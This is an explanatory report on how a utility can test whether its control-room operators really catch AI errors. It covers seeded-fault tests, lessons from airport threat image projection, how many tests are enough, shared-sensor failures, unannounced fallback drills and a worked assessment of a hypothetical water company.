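| Time to a safe state | From the start of the error until the plant is stable within its limits |
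| Endurance without the AI | Hours of acceptable service with the AI off |

An operator who notices an overfilling tank only after water reaches the street has caught the error too late. The assessor should set the deadline before the test, based on the time budget for that decision. The list includes wrong overrides because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error, and because the cost test for overrides requires both the rate of caught errors and the rate of wrong overrides.

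*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns how AI companies review the work of their own AI agents, proposes timing three stages: from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the fix. This would also help a utility, because slow alarms and slow operators need different remedies. The paper also proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that neither AI monitors nor people find. In a control room, the assessor could put a false reading into a copy of the sensor data, instead of typing a wrong recommendation onto the operator's screen, so that the test covers the alarms as well as the operator.

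Reviewing past errors is an easy way to supplement tests of oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies report the share of AI outputs later found to have defects and how long those defects went undiscovered, sorted by severity. A utility could do the same with last year's pump commands, although the count would miss any errors that nobody found.

### Why approval rates and signatures prove little

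Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A careful operator who rejects exactly those 10 has the same 99% approval rate as a careless one who rejects 10 at random and catches, on average, 0.1 errors.

Training hours and signed procedures show that an operator attended a course and received the procedure, but not how she would respond to a wrong forecast at four in the morning. Stein similarly argues that in safety reviews, a signature at the end of an AI-generated document does not prove that anyone reviewed it properly.

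*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always defend its choice afterwards as the best one possible. Setting pass marks before the test removes much of that freedom. A checklist can be enough to fail an arrangement but not to pass one, and the paper suggests adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

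### Running a seeded-fault test

The assessor first chooses errors that could really happen, using the AI's logs, the supplier's fault reports and operators' accounts. The errors should cover the main types of AI error, such as drift and faulty sensors.

Making planted errors hard enough to find takes some effort. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in scientific papers, but the first set was so basic that AI models found them straight away. Harder errors required deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure. A utility could similarly leave a closed valve out of the shift log, so the AI's plan looks fine until the operator asks what the field crew did that morning.

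*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in papers, only a few per copy, and included a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. An assessor could test operators the same way, mixing the faults with many ordinary cases. For each fault, the assessor writes down what the operator should notice, by when, and which responses are safe. An experienced operator from another site should then try the test, because it would be unfair to include a fault that nobody could find from the available readings.

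Testers introduce the seeded fault in a simulator or a shadow copy of the live system, which shows the plant's real data but cannot send commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test an AI system on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. Tests with seeded faults can use the first two stages and omit the third. The other readings must also be consistent with the fault. If a flow meter is stuck, the tank level must still change with the true flow.

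While one operator works at the copy, another runs the real plant. Most hours at the copy should contain no fault, and the faults should fall at different times of the shift, because tests held only at the start of quiet morning shifts would overstate how well operators detect them. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports that airport screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under high workload and then declined faster.

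Straight after each fault, the assessor tells the operator what was false and, if she missed it, asks what she was looking at.

The test needs a few more precautions to prevent harm. Before the session, the assessor sends a command from the copy and confirms that nothing moves in the plant. The session ends if a real emergency occurs. Afterwards, someone deletes the false readings, because engineers might otherwise train the next version of the AI on them.

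The operator knows she is sitting at a copy, so she is probably more alert than usual, and the results will tend to be somewhat optimistic.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded faults on a far larger scale than any control room. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of the bags a screener examines. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test, and the screener looks at the bag again without the false image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent was discussing it in 1964 for radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

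In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This is unusually good evidence that an artificial test measures how well screeners detect real items.

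Screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. A utility can therefore use seeded faults to compare two display designs or to follow a trend, but it shouldn't assume operators would catch the same share of real errors.

The study also shows how many tests it takes to judge one person. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. A dozen seeded faults a year per operator is far too few to reach that level, so the results can be used to judge the oversight arrangement but not to rank the staff.

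A good score at one step is also little evidence of good performance at the others. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that American checkpoint staff failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the inspector general's testers in 2015 hid the items on their bodies. The failures therefore don't contradict the X-ray scores, and X-ray testing could not have detected them.

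Even a mature programme can produce incomplete or unreliable data. GAO found that airports had not sent all their projection results to the national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. The security agency has since fixed this. GAO also reported that the agency had judged the pass rates from one of its own covert-test programmes unreliable. A utility should record results automatically and give them to someone other than the manager whose shift was tested.

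### What differs in a control room

Screeners judge unrelated bags one at a time, and those at the European airport each saw an average of 345 projections in half a year. An operator makes fewer decisions, and they affect one another. The operator must also diagnose and correct the problem, while a screener only has to spot the object. A screener can clear a false image by pressing a button, but a false pressure reading on a live screen could lead an operator to shut off a pump that a hospital needs.

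Frequent testing also improves the performance it measures, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly for this reason. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the utility seeds an error in every 30, operators may catch a larger share of errors than they would in normal work, and the result holds only while the seeding continues. The utility can keep seeding at that rate as a safeguard, or seed rarely and take longer to measure how well operators normally perform.

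### Recognisable tests and lost trust

Staff may learn to spot the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threat images, and 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

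The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images and estimated that without badly aligned objects, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. But this estimate covers only one kind of flaw, and repetition may matter more. Detection rates in the four-year study rose over time, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had got to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

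A utility with few operators can retire a scenario once every crew has seen it. If operators get better at old scenarios but not at new ones, they have probably learned those specific scenarios.

Tests can also erode trust, and the greater danger is that an operator will dismiss a real fault as another test. If the utility runs its tests on a shadow copy, it can promise that everything on the live screens is real. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection.

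Resentment depends more on what managers do with the results. American screeners who fail a covert test must stop doing that task until they complete further training, according to GAO. In a control room, one missed fault is weak evidence about a person, so the utility would do better to agree with staff beforehand that it will use results to change displays, staffing and training. If managers don't see names, a persistently weak operator may go unnoticed, but individual competence checks can deal with that. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that regular feedback can even motivate people who otherwise get almost none from their work. Whether control-room staff would feel the same is unknown.

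### How many seeded faults are enough

If operators miss a share p of errors, the chance that they catch all of n seeded faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If operators miss 5% of faults, their chance of catching all 60 in a test is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If they do catch all 60, the assessor can therefore state with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%. When operators catch all n faults, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 3 ÷ n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss.

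Each miss makes the test longer:

| Misses | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses will fail many good crews. A crew that misses only 2% of faults has about a 30% chance of catching all 60 in a 60-fault test. The assessor should decide in advance how many faults to run and how many misses to allow, because anyone who keeps adding faults until the results look good enough will eventually get a pass.

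A small utility may need years to test enough faults. Suppose eight operators each spend two sessions a month at the shadow copy, and every second session contains a fault. That makes eight faults a month, so testing 60 faults takes seven and a half months and testing 300 takes more than three years. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the AI. A small utility that needs a miss rate below 1% should add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator, or pool results with other utilities that use the same system and displays.

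The calculation also assumes that the test faults resemble real ones and that the results are independent. If all sixty tests use versions of a stuck flow meter, they measure only how well operators notice stuck flow meters.

### When the operator and the AI share a sensor

A safety case may contain a tempting sum. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the operator misses 5% of errors, only 1% × 5% = 0.05% of cases should go wrong unnoticed. The sum is correct only if 5% is the operator's miss rate when the AI is wrong, for the errors that this AI actually makes:

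chance of an uncaught error = chance the AI is wrong × chance the operator misses it, given that the AI is wrong

Suppose 40% of the AI's errors come from a faulty level sensor that also feeds the operator's screen. The false reading makes the AI's command look sensible, so the operator misses 90% of these errors. In 10,000 outputs, the AI makes 100 errors:

| Cause of the AI's error | Errors | Share missed | Uncaught errors |
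|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Anything else | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 39% | 39 |

Multiplying the two headline rates would have predicted five. If a second, separate sensor cut the share missed in the first row to 20%, the total would fall to 11.

The operator and the AI can also fail together even when they share no equipment. A storm may create conditions the AI was not trained on and, at the same time, fill the operator's screen with alarms.

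Seeded faults reveal this dependence only if enough of them are shared failures. If operators catch all 60 faults but only ten involved the shared sensor, the miss rate for shared-sensor faults could still be as high as 26%.

### Switching off the AI without warning

An unannounced fallback drill measures how quickly staff can reach a safe state without the AI and how long they can manage without it. The assessor picks a shift at random, including nights and weekends, blocks the AI's commands and starts timing. Unlike in a training drill, staff get no coaching, and the pass marks are set beforehand. The precautions for live manual practice also apply, including using a simulator where harm could occur within minutes.

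Some drills should block the AI without any message on the screen, so that they also measure how long the crew takes to notice.

A few drills can't establish a success rate. After three successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Drills are mainly useful for finding specific defects, such as a locked cabinet, an outdated telephone number or a newcomer who has never seen the manual display.

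It is harder to test how long a utility can operate without its AI, because few utilities will switch it off for a week. A 24-hour test without the AI includes at least one shift handover and a full daily cycle of demand. For longer periods, the assessor can calculate which resource would run out first, which is often staff.

### Requiring proof before the AI takes over

Ben Green proposes that institutions show people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. A similar rule for fallback could require the owner to prove, before an AI runs a system, that people can keep it going without the AI for a set period, such as 72 hours, within agreed limits. The evidence would include how long people take to reach stable control, the errors they make without the AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill.

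The best time for such a proof is before installation, when the staff still do the job every day. It also gives the utility a baseline for later comparisons. But daily practice makes passing easy, so the result is weak evidence of how the crew would perform five years later. The owner would have to repeat the proof, at least after major changes to the AI or the staff.

The 72-hour figure is arbitrary. A water company might need longer after a cyberattack, and the owner of a forecasting tool might not need to prove anything. For tasks too fast for people, the owner would have to prove that conventional automation can take over. With those adjustments, the proposal seems reasonable for active AI, because an owner who cannot pass the test on the first day has no fallback.

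### Signs that oversight is getting worse

Stein recommends tracking how often people accept or change an AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they check them, and how many inserted errors they catch in blind tests. If people start catching fewer errors or changing fewer recommendations, that may be an early sign of automation bias, which measures of the AI's accuracy would not show. Changes in the approval rate are worth investigating, even though the rate proves little by itself.

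Other signs need no special test:

- Operators approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them.
- Notes explaining disagreements become rare or repeat the same phrase.
- The same two people take part in every drill, or managers keep postponing the drills.
- Crews take longer to reach a safe state than they did last year.

Each may also have an innocent explanation. Operators may override the AI less often because it has improved, so the utility should compare the trend with its seeded-fault results. In a small sample, a drop from 27 catches in 30 faults to 22 in 30 could easily be due to chance, so the utility should test more faults before making expensive changes.

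### A worked assessment

Fernmere Water is a hypothetical company with 12 pumping stations and eight control-room operators. An AI runs the pumps and proposes valve changes for an operator to approve. The company's file shows an approval rate of 99%, 12 hours of AI training per operator and a signed procedure for every task. The assessor reads the file, sets pass marks and then runs 60 seeded faults, 240 ordinary cases and three unannounced drills. A fault caught after more than 30 minutes counts as missed.

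| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed where a separate gauge was available | Below 10%, with 95% confidence | 1 of 48, so below 9.5% | Pass |
| Errors missed where the AI and operator shared a sensor | Below 10%, with 95% confidence | 7 of 12 | Fail |
| Time to notice | Half of catches within 15 minutes | Half within 11 minutes | Pass |
| Correct diagnosis | 75% of caught errors | 41 of 52 (79%) | Pass |
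| Wrong overrides | At most 2% | 2 of 240 (0.8%) | Pass |
| Time to a safe state | 90 minutes, before the fastest-filling tank could overflow | 14, 19 and 47 minutes | Pass |
| Endurance on conventional controllers | 72 hours | A 24-hour run succeeded; staff and supplies would last 72 | Pass |
| Endurance by hand | 24 hours | 12 hours | Fail |

The AI makes about one error in 200 outputs. At the rates in the table, oversight passes the cost test if a missed error costs at least twice as much as a wrong override. A missed error that could flood a street meets that condition.

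The seven misses all came from four stations that each have a single electronic level sensor. When the sensor reads too low, the AI keeps pumping and the operator's screen looks normal. The controller's upper limit uses the same sensor, so it doesn't stop the pumps either. Each of these tanks once had a float switch that would stop the pumps, but the installer disconnected it when the AI was added.

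The slowest drill was at three in the morning, when an operator who had joined after the AI was introduced could not find the list of controller settings and had to phone a colleague. Running the stations by hand takes three people on each 12-hour shift, but only five employees can do it, so the second shift would be one person short.

The assessor concludes that oversight works well enough for the AI to keep running the pumps at eight stations, but not at the other four. Those four return immediately to conventional control, with the float switch reconnected. The AI may resume there once the switch can stop the pumps regardless of the AI's commands, the switch's signal appears on the operator's screen, and operators have caught 29 new sensor faults without missing any, which is enough to show a miss rate below 10%. Fernmere must also train three more people in manual operation within six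 months and put a paper copy of the controller settings at every desk before the next night shift.
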